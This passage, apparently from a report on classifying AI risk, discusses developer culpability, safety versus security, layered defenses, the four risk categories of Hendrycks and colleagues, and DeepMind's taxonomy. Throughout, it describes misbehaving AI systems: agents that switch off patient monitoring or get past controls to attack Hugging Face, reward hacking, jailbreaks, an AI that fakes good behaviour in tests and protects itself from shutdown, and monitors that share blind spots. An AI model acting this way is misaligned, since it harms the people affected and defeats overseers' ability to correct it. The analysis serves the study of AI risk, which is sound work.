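| Recklessness | They knew there was a serious risk of deaths and released the agent anyway, to beat a competitor |
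| Negligence | They took the test results for a glitch, although competent engineers would have investigated |
| Accident | They found the cause, fixed it and checked the fix, but the agent switched off the monitoring for a new reason that no reasonable test would have revealed |

The agent's behavior is the same in every row, and it is always misaligned. Only the executives who wanted the failure fit the ordinary idea of misuse. The 2016 definition of an accident arguably covers all the others, including the company that knew people would die. This is the strongest point in Krueger's favor, because the developer he has in mind is reckless, and calling the outcome an accident puts that developer in the same category as the one that did everything right.

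The ladder is harder to apply when a product has many users. As Ashton notes, even a tiny chance of harm becomes large with enough repetition. If each hospital independently had a 0.5 percent chance of a fatal failure, a company supplying one hospital would probably never see one. With 1,000 hospitals, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.995^1000, or about 99.3 percent. The company would then be almost certain that patients would die somewhere, which looks like oblique intent. Yet a carmaker can predict road deaths with at least as much confidence, and few people would say that it intends them, so someone still has to judge whether the risk was worth taking.

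A company can't reliably reduce its culpability by declining to run the tests, because courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. But it might benefit from a gap in the law. Ashton discusses software that learns, without instruction, to do something that would be a crime if a person did it. The software can't be guilty because it isn't a legal person, and its owner may have lacked the state of mind that the crime requires.

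Ashton mainly aims to define intent for the software itself, which helps answer whether misalignment is an accident. The hospital agent might know that switching off the monitoring endangers patients, while its developer is only negligent. Google DeepMind's distinction between misalignment and mistakes depends on what the system knows, whereas the legal scale of fault, as applied here, depends on what the developer knows. The same event can therefore be misalignment on the system's part and an accident, negligence or recklessness on the developer's.

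Plaintiffs have begun to sue over releases much like the hypothetical one. Seven suits filed in California in November 2025 allege that OpenAI knowingly released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic and manipulative, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). In a 2026 complaint, the Florida Attorney General accuses the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, of "reckless and willful conduct". The complaint also includes counts of negligence, product liability and fraudulent misrepresentation, as reported in The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. The state therefore doesn't have to decide in advance which level of fault it can prove.

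*California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack the "predictable result" of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. Predictability alone would suggest negligence, but the state also alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, which is closer to recklessness. According to Xinhua, the state says in its complaint that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing and had publicly disclosed only 27. How much this shows about the company's foresight depends on how many of the incidents came before the attack.

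OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. That may be a fair complaint about unequal treatment, but it also makes it harder to argue that the problem was unforeseeable.

### Three kinds of remedy

The first response to the attack could be better engineering. If the agents broke into Hugging Face because their training rewarded high scores however they got them, OpenAI could change what it rewards. Random failures have simpler remedies. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging a model's answers over several attempts reduced the variance in proportion to the number of attempts but left the bias unchanged. Averaging would correct the thermostat that swings between 17 and 23 degrees, but not the one that always reads 23. It also helps little when an agent's actions can't be undone.

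Most of the measures OpenAI announced, such as more isolated test environments, tighter restrictions on internet access and additional monitoring, treat the system as an opponent. They don't require anyone to know why the agents attacked, which is an advantage while researchers still have trouble establishing what a model is trying to do. But the measures have to work against agents that have already defeated one set of controls.

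California wants court orders that bind the developer and end the alleged practices, the surrender of any profits from them, and a civil penalty of $2,500 from each of two defendants for every proven violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size. A court might count the violations quite differently, and the orders could matter more than the money.

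In the hospital example, engineers who took a strange test result seriously might have saved the negligent company. The reckless company already had the result and understood it. Better tests would not have changed its decision, but a rule requiring an outside reviewer to approve the release might have.

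## Safety and security

Engineers in older industries distinguish safety, which protects against harm that nobody intended, from security, which protects against harm by an intelligent adversary. Industrial control systems even have separate standards for the two, IEC 61508 for safety and IEC 62443 for security. A guide to using them together, IEC's *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2020), describes safety as protection from unintentional hazards and security as defense against intentional threats. (IEC is the International Electrotechnical Commission, which publishes both standards.)

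Safety and security address different sources of harm, though the harm itself can be identical. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency, nuclear safety and nuclear security both aim to protect people, property and the environment from radiation, but security deals with theft, sabotage and other malicious acts. The same leak would be a safety failure if a worn valve caused it and a security failure if a saboteur opened the valve.

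In *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) distinguish safety, which protects the world from harm by an AI system, from security, which protects the system from outsiders who would damage or exploit it. They apply this distinction to jailbreaking, in which users trick a chatbot into ignoring its restrictions. They argue that a jailbreak is a security failure even if nobody gets hurt, because the restrictions gave way under attack, and that the same weakness will matter more as models become more capable. They were replying to critics who said the bomb-making advice people obtained through jailbreaks was too naive to be dangerous.

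Intent is not always clear-cut. *Safety of machinery* (2023), a standard on protecting machines' safety controls, focuses on intentional malicious actions and excludes foreseeable misuse, such as physically bypassing a control. A worker who bypasses a control to save time acts deliberately but doesn't want to injure anyone. Qi and colleagues note that some people likewise try to make chatbots misbehave out of curiosity or for fun.

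### Random faults and intelligent attackers

In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) use the example of Alice sending Bob a message to explain why the two fields need different methods. Noise on the line may garble the message, so Alice attaches a checksum, a number computed from the text. Bob repeats the computation, and if his result doesn't match, he knows something went wrong. But a checksum doesn't protect against an attacker, Eve, who can rewrite the message and compute a matching checksum. To let Bob detect Eve's changes, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key she shares with him.

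Estimates of risk have the same weakness. Safety standards such as ISO/IEC Guide 51 define risk by the probability and severity of harm to people, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, so safety engineers need to know how often things fail. Suppose a company uses two filters to block dangerous requests to its chatbot, and each filter misses 1 request in 100. If the failures are independent, both filters miss the same request

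0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

of the time, or once in 10,000 requests. A third filter of the same quality would reduce this to one in a million.

Independent failure is hard to achieve even when nobody is attacking. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, write that claims that different versions of a program fail independently are rarely, if ever, correct. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, described in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), separately written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem.

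Suppose that 1 dangerous request in 100 is unusually hard to recognize, and that each of two filters misses half of the hard requests and about 1 in 200 of the others. Each filter then misses about 1 dangerous request in 100 overall. About 1 in 400 gets past both filters, which is 25 times the 1 in 10,000 predicted by multiplying their overall miss rates. The second filter still helps, since one filter alone would miss four times as many.

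Even when the filters fail independently, the figure of 1 in 10,000 describes only how often ordinary use happens to hit a gap in both. If there are a million possible dangerous requests, all equally common, 100 of them get past both filters. An attacker has to find only one of these and can then send it every time. According to Qi and colleagues, an attacker might be able to exploit a fault 100 percent of the time even if accidents would trigger it only once in a million times.

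How long the search takes depends on what the attacker can learn along the way. Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, considers attackers who break one safeguard at a time and can get past it whenever they like from then on. On average, the number of failed attempts before they have broken all of them is

N = n(1 − p) / p,

where n is the number of safeguards and p is the chance that an attempt gets past any one of them. With two filters that each miss 1 request in 100, this comes to 2 × 0.99/0.01, or 198.

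| | Two filters | Three filters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a random dangerous request gets past every filter | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Average failed attempts for an attacker who learns nothing | About 10,000 | About 1,000,000 |
| Average failed attempts for an attacker who breaks one filter at a time | 198 | 297 |
| Failed attempts for an attacker who already knows a request that works | 0 | 0 |

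The third filter makes the search 100 times longer for an attacker who learns nothing, but adds only 99 attempts for one who learns.

Extra layers become more valuable if the company can catch attackers during an attack. Suppose that after each failed attempt, the company has a 5 percent chance of noticing, locking the attacker out and repairing the filters. The attacker has about a 17 percent chance of breaking one filter before getting caught, a 3 percent chance of breaking two, and a 0.5 percent chance of breaking three. Each filter still multiplies the protection, but by about 6 instead of 100. This supports Lohn's main conclusion that a few more defenses can make up for an enormous increase in the number of attackers.

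Lohn's formula underestimates the risk, however. It assumes that every attacker needs the average number of attempts, and so puts the chance of breaking two filters undetected at about 1 in 26,000. Some attackers succeed early by luck, and they account for most of the danger.

Some security specialists doubt that such probabilities mean anything, because attacks are deliberate. Littlewood and Strigini answer that the owner of a system doesn't know what attackers will do or when they will succeed, and that probability is the right way to express this uncertainty. They admit that the estimates vary greatly in quality. Mass vandalism produces plenty of data, but a one-off attack by a hostile government is almost impossible to predict statistically. *Safety Versus Security*, a paper from the nuclear industry, gives a more pessimistic assessment, that any probability of malicious behavior is difficult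 to justify with confidence.

Security researchers tend to plan for the worst case. Qi and colleagues describe safety work as reducing the average loss over the situations a system is likely to encounter, and security work as reducing the largest loss an adversary could cause. A filter that stops 99 percent of accidental harm improves safety, but security researchers may largely dismiss a defense once someone has found a single attack that beats it.

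Designers who know how attackers get in can build layers of defense that fail together less often than independent layers would. Littlewood and Strigini recommend making each layer especially strong against the threats most likely to get through the others. If the first filter often misses requests written in code, the second should be designed to catch them. In principle, two filters that each miss 1 request in 100 might then never miss the same one.

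### Attacks on AI and misaligned AI

Lin and colleagues distinguish AI safety from AI security by intent. It is a safety problem if a medical system misreads an X-ray because the image is flawed, and a security problem if someone tampers with the system's training data to skew its diagnoses. Security also covers users who trick a chatbot into writing malicious code and thieves who steal a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training and needs to run.

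Shah and colleagues expect testing and other safety engineering practices to work about as well against ordinary AI mistakes as against human ones. They note that such practices have already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, though this is partly because their paper sets a very high bar for "severe".

Misalignment is harder to classify. Lin and colleagues place it under safety, which fits their definition because no person is attacking the system. But a misaligned AI system may search for security gaps as a human attacker would. The agents that reached Hugging Face had to get around several controls, however one interprets their aims.

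A misaligned system may start with more access than Eve, the eavesdropper in cryptography examples, who lacks the secret key. If a company has given the system passwords and access to internal code, it already has the equivalent of that key. Some developers, including Google DeepMind, therefore borrow methods that organizations use to protect themselves against insiders.

Some misaligned systems will not search for gaps. A cleaning robot that knocks over vases does not try to hide the damage, and ordinary tests should reveal the problem. Treating every misaligned system as an adversary would waste effort, but developers may not know in advance which kind they have.

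Adding more safeguards is the usual answer to this uncertainty. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares layered defenses to vaccines, masks and hand-washing, which together reduce infections substantially, though none is fully effective. It also warns that layers are unlikely to be enough on their own because they focus on preventing accidents. The comparison leaves out deliberate evasion, since viruses don't plan ways around masks. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) objects that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth".

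Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show that the benefit of combining alignment techniques depends on how correlated their failures are. Suppose developers combine ten techniques, each of which fails 1 time in 10 and any of which would be enough to keep the system safe. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together 1 time in 10 billion. If the techniques always fail together, the risk is still 1 in 10, the same as with a single technique.

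Dung and Mai looked for conditions that might defeat several of seven techniques at once, such as a sudden jump in AI capabilities, and tentatively found many. Their analysis is theoretical, so it doesn't establish where the real risk lies between 1 in 10 and 1 in 10 billion. But it suggests that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails for unusual reasons, even if it fails more often. If a developer's only technique fails 1 time in 10, adding a second that fails independently 1 time in 5 would cut the risk to 1 in 50, while adding one that always fails alongside the first would not reduce it at all.

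Safeguards that are themselves AI systems are especially likely to share weaknesses. *SAGE* (2026) warns that layers built on the same training data, base models or infrastructure fail together. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites evidence that different models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge favors models similar to itself. If a company uses one copy of a model to monitor another, the monitor may therefore miss the mistakes it would have made itself. The problem is worse if the monitored model is misaligned, because it might discover what the monitor overlooks by examining its own weaknesses.

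### One field or two

The case for merging the fields starts from the fact that security failures often lead to safety failures. A hacker who takes over a self-driving car can make it crash, even if its designers prepared it well for rain. Training chatbots to refuse harmful requests works reasonably well with ordinary users, but Qi and colleagues point out that determined attackers rephrase their requests until the refusals stop, and conclude that security is often a precondition for safety.

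Treating safety and security as separate fields can also leave gaps. American medical device makers already had to manage safety risks, but the Food and Drug Administration had to issue guidance in 2014 to make sure they considered cybersecurity, and Congress legislated on the subject in 2022. In AI research, a National Science Foundation program on safe learning systems explicitly excluded work on defending them against adversaries. Qi and colleagues found a similar imbalance in Meta's 2023 technical report on its Llama 2 models, where the word "safety" appears 299 times and "security" appears five times, none of them in a discussion of AI security. Word counts are a crude measure, but the medical example is strong evidence that a safety process can overlook attackers.

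The main argument for keeping safety and security as separate fields is that each may judge the other's work by the wrong standard. For example, developers can put an invisible watermark in AI-generated text to help people recognize it. A determined attacker can remove the watermark by rewording the text, so it may fail as a security measure, but it can still help in the many cases where nobody tries to remove it. A merged field that accepted only defenses against the strongest attackers might discard inexpensive measures that prevent accidents.

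Safety and security sometimes conflict. In adversarial training, developers train a model on inputs designed to fool it, which makes it harder to attack but can make it less accurate on ordinary inputs. For a medical system that few people attack, the extra errors could do more harm than the attacks. Measuring safety and security separately makes this trade-off easier to see.

The distinction between safety and security also matters in diplomacy. The United States often found it easier to share nuclear safety techniques with other countries than nuclear security techniques, which could reveal weaknesses in its own systems. Negotiators had to specify which they meant, especially since Chinese and Russian each use a single word for both (*anquan* and *bezopasnost*). *The SEMA referential framework* (Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet, 2010) describes how the terms' meanings change with context even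 within engineering, which causes problems when several disciplines work on the same infrastructure.

Most of these arguments are compatible. One team can be responsible for both safety and security and still report the failure rate in ordinary use separately from performance under attack. Lin et al. and Qi et al. both favor something like this, with distinct objectives inside a common risk management system. Menon and Vidalis caution that combining the two is complex in practice, because safety and security specialists assess threats differently and use different criteria for how much risk to accept.

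A merged field might also take the name "security", as Britain's AI Safety Institute did in 2025, and the word could narrow attention to hostile states and criminals. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* lists only human adversaries: hackers, criminal organizations, state-sponsored actors and malicious insiders. Qi and colleagues warn that confusing safety with security can lead people to neglect either one, but the Llama 2 example shows neglect of security, so the evidence for this concern is weaker. The concern is most plausible for misalignment, because a security team looking for human enemies wouldn't find any, and a safety team testing for random faults could miss a system that searches for gaps.

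## Malicious use, racing, organizational failure and rogue AI

A safety team and a security team can both examine an AI system closely and still overlook the company that built it, or the rivals that company is trying to beat. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, give each of these a category of its own. Their scheme has four parts, which stand for four types of cause:

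| Category | Type of cause | How it could lead to catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Intentional | Someone deliberately uses AI to cause widespread harm |
| AI race | Environmental or structural | Competition pushes companies and governments to deploy unsafe AI or hand control to it |
| Organizational risks | Accidental | People and complex technology interact in ways that nobody foresaw |
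| Rogue AI | Internal | An AI system pursues goals that conflict with human interests, and people cannot steer it |

Rogue AI is roughly what other authors call misalignment, so the scheme separates misalignment from ordinary accidents. It also treats competition as a category equal to both. Hendrycks kept the four categories from *Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* in a later textbook.

### The scenarios and the remedies

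Hendrycks and colleagues wrote for a wide audience and illustrated each category with fiction. In their story about malicious use, a biotechnology startup shares a powerful bioengineering model with approved researchers, and within weeks someone leaks it. An extremist group has tried for years to make a deadly virus but lacks the expertise. It succeeds with the leaked model, and millions of people die.

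Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the training and equipment to create new pathogens, and they assume that the chance of an engineered pandemic is proportional to the size of this group. If AI made the group ten times larger, the risk would be ten times higher. The risk could rise faster than that if the newcomers were less stable than the existing experts. In 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, the interviewer Robert Wiblin suggests that people who had to become professors to get access to dangerous technology may have passed through filters for psychological stability, which newcomers would skip. The risk could also rise more slowly, because someone with good instructions still needs a laboratory.

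Hendrycks and colleagues' remedies for malicious use mostly limit access. Developers would check who their customers are, keep dangerous biological knowledge out of general-purpose models and watch for unusual activity. The law would hold developers liable for harm they could have prevented. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn against restricting access too much, since a government that limited powerful AI to a few trusted groups might use it to entrench itself.

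Racing can lead to catastrophe even if nobody intends harm. If military leaders saw a 10 percent chance of losing control of superhuman AI weapons by building them, and a 99 percent chance of losing a war by not building them, Hendrycks and colleagues think that rational leaders might accept the 10 percent risk, even if losing control meant human extinction. They also describe a scenario in which several countries let AI systems retaliate automatically because each fears a surprise attack. All of them would prefer less automation, but none trusts the others to hold back. One system then mistakenly detects an attack and strikes, the other side's systems strike back, and the war is over before anyone understands how it began.

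Companies face a milder version of the same pressure. In 2023 Microsoft executive Sam Schillace wrote in an internal email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry just then about problems the company could fix later. Proposed remedies for racing include safety rules that bind every competitor, international agreements with verification, and a guarantee that only humans can decide to launch nuclear weapons. Countries might eventually develop advanced AI together, as European countries did when they built the physics laboratory CERN.

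Rogue AI often begins with reward hacking, which Hendrycks and colleagues call proxy gaming. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained an AI system to play a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The system found a spot where it could hit the same three targets repeatedly. It crashed into other boats, set its own boat on fire and never finished the race, but scored higher than it would have by racing properly. The agents that attacked Hugging Face may have been gaming a proxy in a similar way.

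The story about rogue AI adds deception. A company trains a system until it passes every safety test, but the system has only learned to behave well during tests and still has a goal of preserving itself. It stays helpful until so many people depend on it that shutting it down would be extremely disruptive, and then it starts to secure its own hardware. Most of the proposed remedies are technical, such as methods for making models honest and for finding hidden behavior inside them. More simply, companies could keep AI out of critical infrastructure and other places where switching it off would be too disruptive, and governments could agree on a shared off-switch.

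### Why organizations have accidents

The organizational category draws on *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow's book about nuclear plants and other hazardous technologies. Perrow argued that accidents are normal in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, the parts affect one another in ways the designers didn't plan. In a tightly coupled system, there is so little slack that one fault quickly causes the next. If a chemical plant loses its cooling, for example, its operators may have only minutes to respond.

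At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a yellow maintenance tag covered the lights that showed a valve's position, so the operators did not notice that the valve was closed. The tag and the lights both worked, but no engineer had considered what would happen if one covered the other. Chin points out that in such systems, small failures can combine into a catastrophe even if each component appears to work as intended.

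AI developers have had small accidents of this kind. OpenAI researchers once accidentally reversed the sign of a model's training reward while tidying up code. The model was supposed to learn to write uplifting text, but overnight it learned to write hateful and sexually explicit text. This trivial slip did damage because training ran for hours without anyone stopping it, which is a sign of tight coupling. A rule that paused training whenever the output changed sharply would have loosened the coupling.

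Perrow's theory suggests that such accidents are inevitable. Other researchers have studied "high-reliability organizations", such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control systems, which do dangerous work for years without a catastrophe. Hendrycks and colleagues accept both findings, so they expect accidents in AI development but want companies to organize themselves to keep accidents from becoming disasters.

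Preventing organizational failure depends partly on safety culture, which means that employees treat safety as a goal of their work and can report problems without fear. NASA lacked it in January 1986, when managers anxious to keep to a busy schedule launched the space shuttle Challenger despite evidence of potentially fatal flaws. Rules alone are a poor substitute for it. According to Bruce Blair, a former nuclear launch officer, the US Air Force for years set the codes that unlocked its intercontinental missiles to 00000000.

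Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend layered defense, which they explain with the "Swiss cheese model". Each safeguard has holes, but a hazard gets through a stack of them only where the holes line up. They recommend combining outside testers, monitoring, information security, a chief risk officer and an audit team that reports to the board. They also suggest that at least 30 percent of a laboratory's research scientists work on safety. A bad safety culture makes the holes line up, because executives who ignore the testers will probably ignore the auditors too.

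In the fourth story, an AI company hires a chief risk officer only because regulations require one. The officer warns that the next model could help hackers, and the other executives reply that their competitors do even less about safety. After the release, an inexperienced hacker nearly breaks into a large bank with the model's help. The company blocks that trick and carries on. The officer resigns but has signed an agreement not to criticize the company, so the public hears nothing. Terrorists later use a more capable model to steal nuclear and biological secrets from governments.

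Hendrycks and colleagues argue that organizations can fail without competitive pressure, but some of their historical cases are doubtful evidence for this. One is the Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk that accidentally released anthrax in 1979, killing at least 66 people. Hendrycks and colleagues blame bad procedures and poor maintenance, and say the laboratory faced little competitive pressure. That is an odd description of a Cold War military laboratory, though it may be true of its day-to-day work. The 1984 gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people, also followed years of neglected maintenance, but they list it under racing because the owner was cutting costs as profits fell. One could reasonably list Sverdlovsk under racing, because of the arms race, and Bhopal under organizational failure, because of the neglected maintenance.

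### Hazards and risk factors

The leaked bioengineering model and the deceptive AI system could kill people even if no companies were competing. Racing and weak organizations mostly do harm indirectly. In the stories, the military race is deadly because a retaliation system malfunctions, and the company's carelessness is deadly because terrorists get hold of its model. Hendrycks and colleagues describe all four categories as "proximate causes", and in one passage they call competition and organizational factors "hazards". If a hazard is something that can do harm directly, malicious use and rogue AI fit the word much better than racing and organizational failure.

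The fit isn't perfect. An organization can release a faulty system that kills people by itself, though in that case the hazard is the system. Competition might also lead companies to replace so many workers with AI that people lose control of the economy, without any attack or rogue system.

People who study disasters often divide risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. In an earthquake, the hazard is the shaking, exposure is how many people live nearby, and vulnerability is how easily their houses fall down. An earthquake in an empty desert harms nobody because nobody is exposed to it. With AI, the hazard might be a system that resists being shut down. Exposure would depend on how many power grids and hospitals rely on it, and vulnerability on whether their staff could manage without it. Racing can worsen all three, since companies in a hurry may build a less safe system, connect it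 to more things and lay off the people who know how to do the work by hand.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord calls conditions like this risk factors. An existential risk is one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, and a risk factor makes such a catastrophe more likely, or makes people less able to respond to one, but isn't necessarily an existential risk itself. The usual example is a war between great powers. Humanity might well survive the fighting, but the countries involved could develop new biological weapons or use the nuclear weapons they have. EA Forum's *Existential risk factor* uses the term "security factor" for anything that makes an existential catastrophe less likely. A reliable treaty between AI developers would be one.

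*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) applies Ord's idea to AI that already exists. It includes a graph with arrows from present-day AI, through its effects on politics, cybersecurity and public information, to nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and unaligned AGI. On one path, the algorithms that choose what people see on social media help spread false claims about vaccines, people lose trust in health officials, and the next pandemic is harder to contain. On another, an AI arms race leads developers to neglect safety and draws money and attention away from other dangers. If developers are still neglecting safety when they build an AGI, the result could be catastrophic.

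The graph gives good reason to think AI could contribute to existential risk before anyone builds an AGI. It doesn't show how much, because Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen present the idea as a hypothesis and put no numbers on the arrows. Some of the effects may be tiny. For example, one arrow connects the energy used in training AI to climate catastrophe. They cite a figure of 300 metric tons of carbon dioxide for one language model, while the world emits tens of billions of tons a year. Later models have needed far more energy, but it would take an enormous number of them to make this route a serious existential threat.

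Whether something is a hazard or a risk factor also depends on the outcome. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen discuss AI surveillance, which might help a repressive government stay in power indefinitely. By Ord's definition, a permanent worldwide dictatorship would be an existential catastrophe. Surveillance that only made citizens distrust health officials would be a risk factor.

Chin encountered a similar difficulty when drawing pathway models, which are diagrams that trace a hazard to an event and its consequences. For biological weapons, the hazard is a model with dangerous capabilities, the event is the release of a pathogen, and the consequence is mass death. Chin counts the model as the hazard although it could equally help cure diseases, and admits that this choice is partly subjective. The choice is practical because AI developers already test for capabilities. The diagram also shows that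 governments can act at either end of the pathway, by restricting the model or by preparing for a pandemic.

A race between countries is harder to draw this way. Chin treats the race as the cause of a hazard, an unstable international situation that almost any event could turn into a war. Most remedies would be diplomatic and have little to do with how anyone builds AI.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, follow the chain further, from the first failure through its spread, the failure of attempts to stop it, and the loss of any chance to recover. They insist that each step needs its own evidence. An experiment in which an AI system deceives its testers supports the first step but provides little evidence about whether people could recover from the damage. The number of steps also matters, because if there are four and each has an even chance of following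 from the one before, the whole chain happens about 6 percent of the time. Sienicki and Sienicki decline to estimate the probability of extinction and warn against putting every pathway into one equation.

### Shares that add up to more than 100 percent

Invented numbers can still show how a hazard and a risk factor combine. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a company builds a misaligned system, and a 60 percent chance that the company is racing. If it builds such a system while racing, catastrophe follows 25 percent of the time, because nobody stops to check. If it isn't racing, catastrophe follows only 5 percent of the time. Assume for now that racing doesn't affect whether the system is misaligned. The total risk is then

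0.2 × (0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.05) = 0.034,

or 3.4 percent.

| Change | Remaining risk | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody races | 1.0% | 71% |
| Nobody builds a misaligned system | 0% | 100% |
| The chance of racing falls by half | 2.2% | 35% |
| The chance of misalignment falls by half | 1.7% | 50% |

Removing the race would eliminate 2.4 of the 3.4 percentage points of risk, or 71 percent, and removing misalignment would eliminate all 3.4, or 100 percent. These shares add up to 171 percent because the 2.4 points require both a race and a misaligned system, so they are counted twice.

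One could make the shares add up to 100 percent by removing the causes one at a time. If racing is removed first, it accounts for 71 percent and misalignment for the remaining 29. If misalignment is removed first, it accounts for the full 100 percent and racing for none. Averaging the two orders gives misalignment about 65 percent and racing about 35, but neither average predicts what would happen if somebody stopped the race.

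The shares also depend on whether racing makes misalignment more likely. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen expect racing to make developers careless about safety, so it might well make misaligned systems more common. Suppose that the chance of building a misaligned system is 30 percent for a racing company and 5 percent for any other. The overall chance of misalignment is still 20 percent, but the risk of catastrophe rises to 4.6 percent. Without racing it would be 0.25 percent, so racing now accounts for about 95 percent of the risk.

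A risk factor can even account for a larger share of the risk than any single hazard. If we add to the original numbers a separate chance of catastrophe through misuse, 3 percent if the company is racing and protects its model badly and 1 percent if it isn't racing, the total rises by 2.2 points on average, to about 5.6 percent. Removing misalignment would cut this total by 61 percent and removing misuse would cut it by 39 percent, but removing racing would cut it by 64 percent because racing makes both hazards worse. *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor* similarly describes conflict between major powers as something that affects several other existential risks.

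Hendrycks and colleagues think that a failure to stop AI races would be the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at one in six and, according to Fodor (2020), attributes about ten of those roughly seventeen percentage points to unaligned AI. Both could be right, because misalignment and racing could each account for most of the risk if a race is what makes unaligned AI so dangerous. The two sides would disagree only if they predicted different results from the same change, such as a treaty that slowed every developer down.

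*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the existence of several hazards is a reason not to race to win. A country that beat its rivals to a well-aligned AGI would have dealt with misalignment, but someone could still misuse the system, then or many years later. The paper concedes that most of the dangers are present even when only the rival is racing. But a country that races makes its rival more likely to race, so holding back can reduce the risk on both sides.

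When each of several causes is enough to produce a catastrophe alone, their shares of the total risk can add up to much less than 100 percent. Suppose two independent dangers each have a 90 percent chance of destroying civilization. The total risk is 99 percent, and removing either danger lowers it only to 90 percent, so each seems to account for about 9 percent of the total. The effect nearly disappears at lower levels of risk. If each danger has a 10 percent chance, the total is 19 percent and removing one lowers it by 9 points, so the two shares add up to about 95 percent. In an online discussion of work by Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, Elga agreed that how risks combine makes little practical difference when all of them are close to zero.

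Estimates of how much each risk contributes to the total influence how people want to spend money. *A critique of The Precipice* quotes a principle from Ord's book that the world should spend on each risk in proportion to its contribution if the risks are equally easy to reduce or nobody knows which is easiest. The critics object that Ord doesn't prove this and hardly tries to estimate how easy each risk is to reduce. Overlapping causes add another problem, because their contributions don't add up to 100 percent, as the shares of a budget must.

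Comparing specific projects avoids the problem. In the original example, suppose the same money could fund either research that makes misaligned systems 30 percent less likely or a treaty that makes racing 90 percent less likely. The research would cut the total risk by 30 percent and the treaty by 64 percent, although misalignment has the larger share. But if the treaty had only a one-in-three chance of taking effect, its expected benefit would fall to about 21 percent, and the research would be the better choice.

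## How AI developers divide the risks

Google DeepMind's scheme of April 2025, which Shah and colleagues built around the available remedies, has four areas: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks.

In one taxonomy, misuse occurs when a user deliberately gets an AI system to cause harm against the developer's intent. Misalignment occurs when the system itself knowingly causes such harm. A mistake is harm that follows directly from a short series of outputs, when the user did not ask for the result and the system did not know the outputs would cause harm the developer did not intend. Structural risks come from the interaction of several people, organizations or AI systems. A harm is structural if changing one person's behavior, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented it.

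The scheme classifies a harmful event by whether the user wanted the harm, whether the system knew that its developer would object, and whether a change in one actor would have prevented it. The first two tests assume that the developer has good intentions. If a developer built a system to attack people and it did so, the harm would be neither misuse nor misalignment by these definitions.

### What an AI system knows

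Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" in an unusually wide sense. They call a system's behavior misaligned if it causes harm for "intrinsic reasons" that its designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, so it must be present somewhere in the system or its training. The system need not be able to put this factor into words. It is enough if researchers could detect it with a probe, a small program trained to read a model's internal activity.

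Extrinsic reasons lie in the outside world. Suppose a chatbot makes a joke about death that would normally be funny, but the user is at a funeral and has not told the chatbot. This counts as a mistake because nothing in the system could have revealed the funeral.

The wide definition covers systems that have no plan and hide nothing. For example, a loan-screening model is misaligned if part of it lowers an applicant's score because of race. The definition also covers systems that deceive themselves. In another of the paper's examples, training rewards a stock-trading system for making money and penalizes it for insider trading only when it gets caught. The system might come to "honestly believe" that its trades were legitimate, perhaps by forgetting the fraud. A narrower definition that required the system to know it had done something wrong would exclude this case, even though training had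 rewarded the system's ignorance.

The definition also suits a remedy that Shah and colleagues call informed oversight. If overseers had all the information a system had when it produced an output, and always judged correctly whether to endorse that output, they could rule out misalignment. This works only if that information includes habits the system cannot report, similar to a person's unconscious biases. Because intrinsic reasons are all in the system or its training, engineers can look for misalignment by examining the model, but for misuse, mistakes and structural risks they also have to examine the setting in which people use it.

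The disadvantage is that the border between misalignment and mistakes is blurred. Shah and colleagues give a present-day example of a mistake, in which an AI system treated a joke as serious advice and suggested adding glue to pizza to make the cheese stick. If a probe showed that the model had represented the joke as sarcasm, the same advice would arguably be misalignment. Some of the problems classed as "accidents" in 2016 also change category. For example, a cleaning robot that breaks a vase because its objective covers only cleaning has a faulty training input, which is an intrinsic reason.

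### One overloaded power line

Small changes to the paper's example of an AI agent that overloads a power line move it through all four areas:

| What happened | Area | A remedy that fits |
|---|---|---|
| A technician noted the fault on paper, and the agent never received the note | Mistake | Check each action against the line's condition before carrying it out |
| The agent had the note, but its training rewarded cheap power, so it used the line anyway | Misalignment | Supervise training better and limit what the agent can do alone |
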